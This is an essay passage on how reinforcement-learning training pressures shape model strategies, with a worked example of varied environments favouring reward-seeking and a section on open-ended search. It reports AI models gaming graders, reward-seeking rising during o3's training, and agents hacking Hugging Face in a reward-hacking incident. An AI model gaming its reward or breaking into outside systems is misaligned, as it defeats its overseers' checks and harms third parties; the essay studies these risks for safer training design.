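Training in many environments helps prevent exploits that depend on one simulator's physics, because they fail in the others, but it can also favour a more general exploit. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including working out what the grader rewards.

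As an invented example, suppose a trick that works in one environment starts out 100 times as common there as the habit of working out what the grader wants. Each batch that rewards a strategy multiplies its odds by e^0.05, or about 1.05. With 200 batches in a single environment, both strategies gain equally and the trick stays 100 times as common. If the designers spread the 200 batches evenly over 20 environments, each environment's trick gains from only 10 batches, while the general habit gains from all 200. The habit ends up about 134 times as common as the trick.

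*Physics of RL*, an earlier essay with a toy model, similarly concludes that enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at the start. A general problem-solving skill would benefit in the same way, so variety also helps discoveries that carry over between tasks.

The evidence from real models is mixed. Højmark and colleagues suspected that rewarding outcomes was the main cause of reward-seeking, since attending to the grader works under almost any reward, and they found that reward-seeking increased during the training of o3. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) repeated the test on the open model Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning and found no such increase. The models and their training differ in many ways, so this neither refutes the result for o3 nor shows whether variety made the difference.

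If every environment rewards passing visible tests, doing so may be the most general strategy. Designers who vary the environments should therefore vary the graders too, and include some that check the work in ways the others do not.

### The case for open-ended search

All the restrictive methods above assume that designers already know roughly what a good strategy looks like. Supporters of open-ended search object that the most valuable discoveries are the ones nobody would have approved in advance. Heute's *KI-Agenten auf einsamer Insel ausgesetzt* describes an experiment in which MIT researchers left 13 agents, built on Claude Opus 4.7, on a simulated island for 30 hours without a task. The agents invented their own games and challenges. Six learned to throw objects further by releasing them mid-jump, which the researchers had not expected.

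When the researchers later set tasks, such as carrying as many objects as possible to the highest peak, these agents clearly beat agents new to the island. Part of the advantage may have come from knowing the terrain, so a fairer comparison would use agents that had spent 30 hours there on assigned tasks.

Open-ended search also avoids one source of exploits, because an agent without a score has nothing to game. But people must still decide which of its inventions to use. Farquhar and colleagues reply that Move 37 came from a game with an exact reward. When the reward may be wrong, a strategy that nobody understands could be a discovery, or it could have led the agent into a situation where the reward is no longer meaningful. They argue that people cannot always tell which.

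One compromise is to search freely in a sandbox and use only the strategies that pass the judge's tests. This works well for FunSearch, whose output is easy to check. It works less well if the search itself can do harm before anyone judges the result. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in what TechRadar calls the most famous case of reward hacking. A judge who examined only the agents' final answers would have been too late to prevent the hack.
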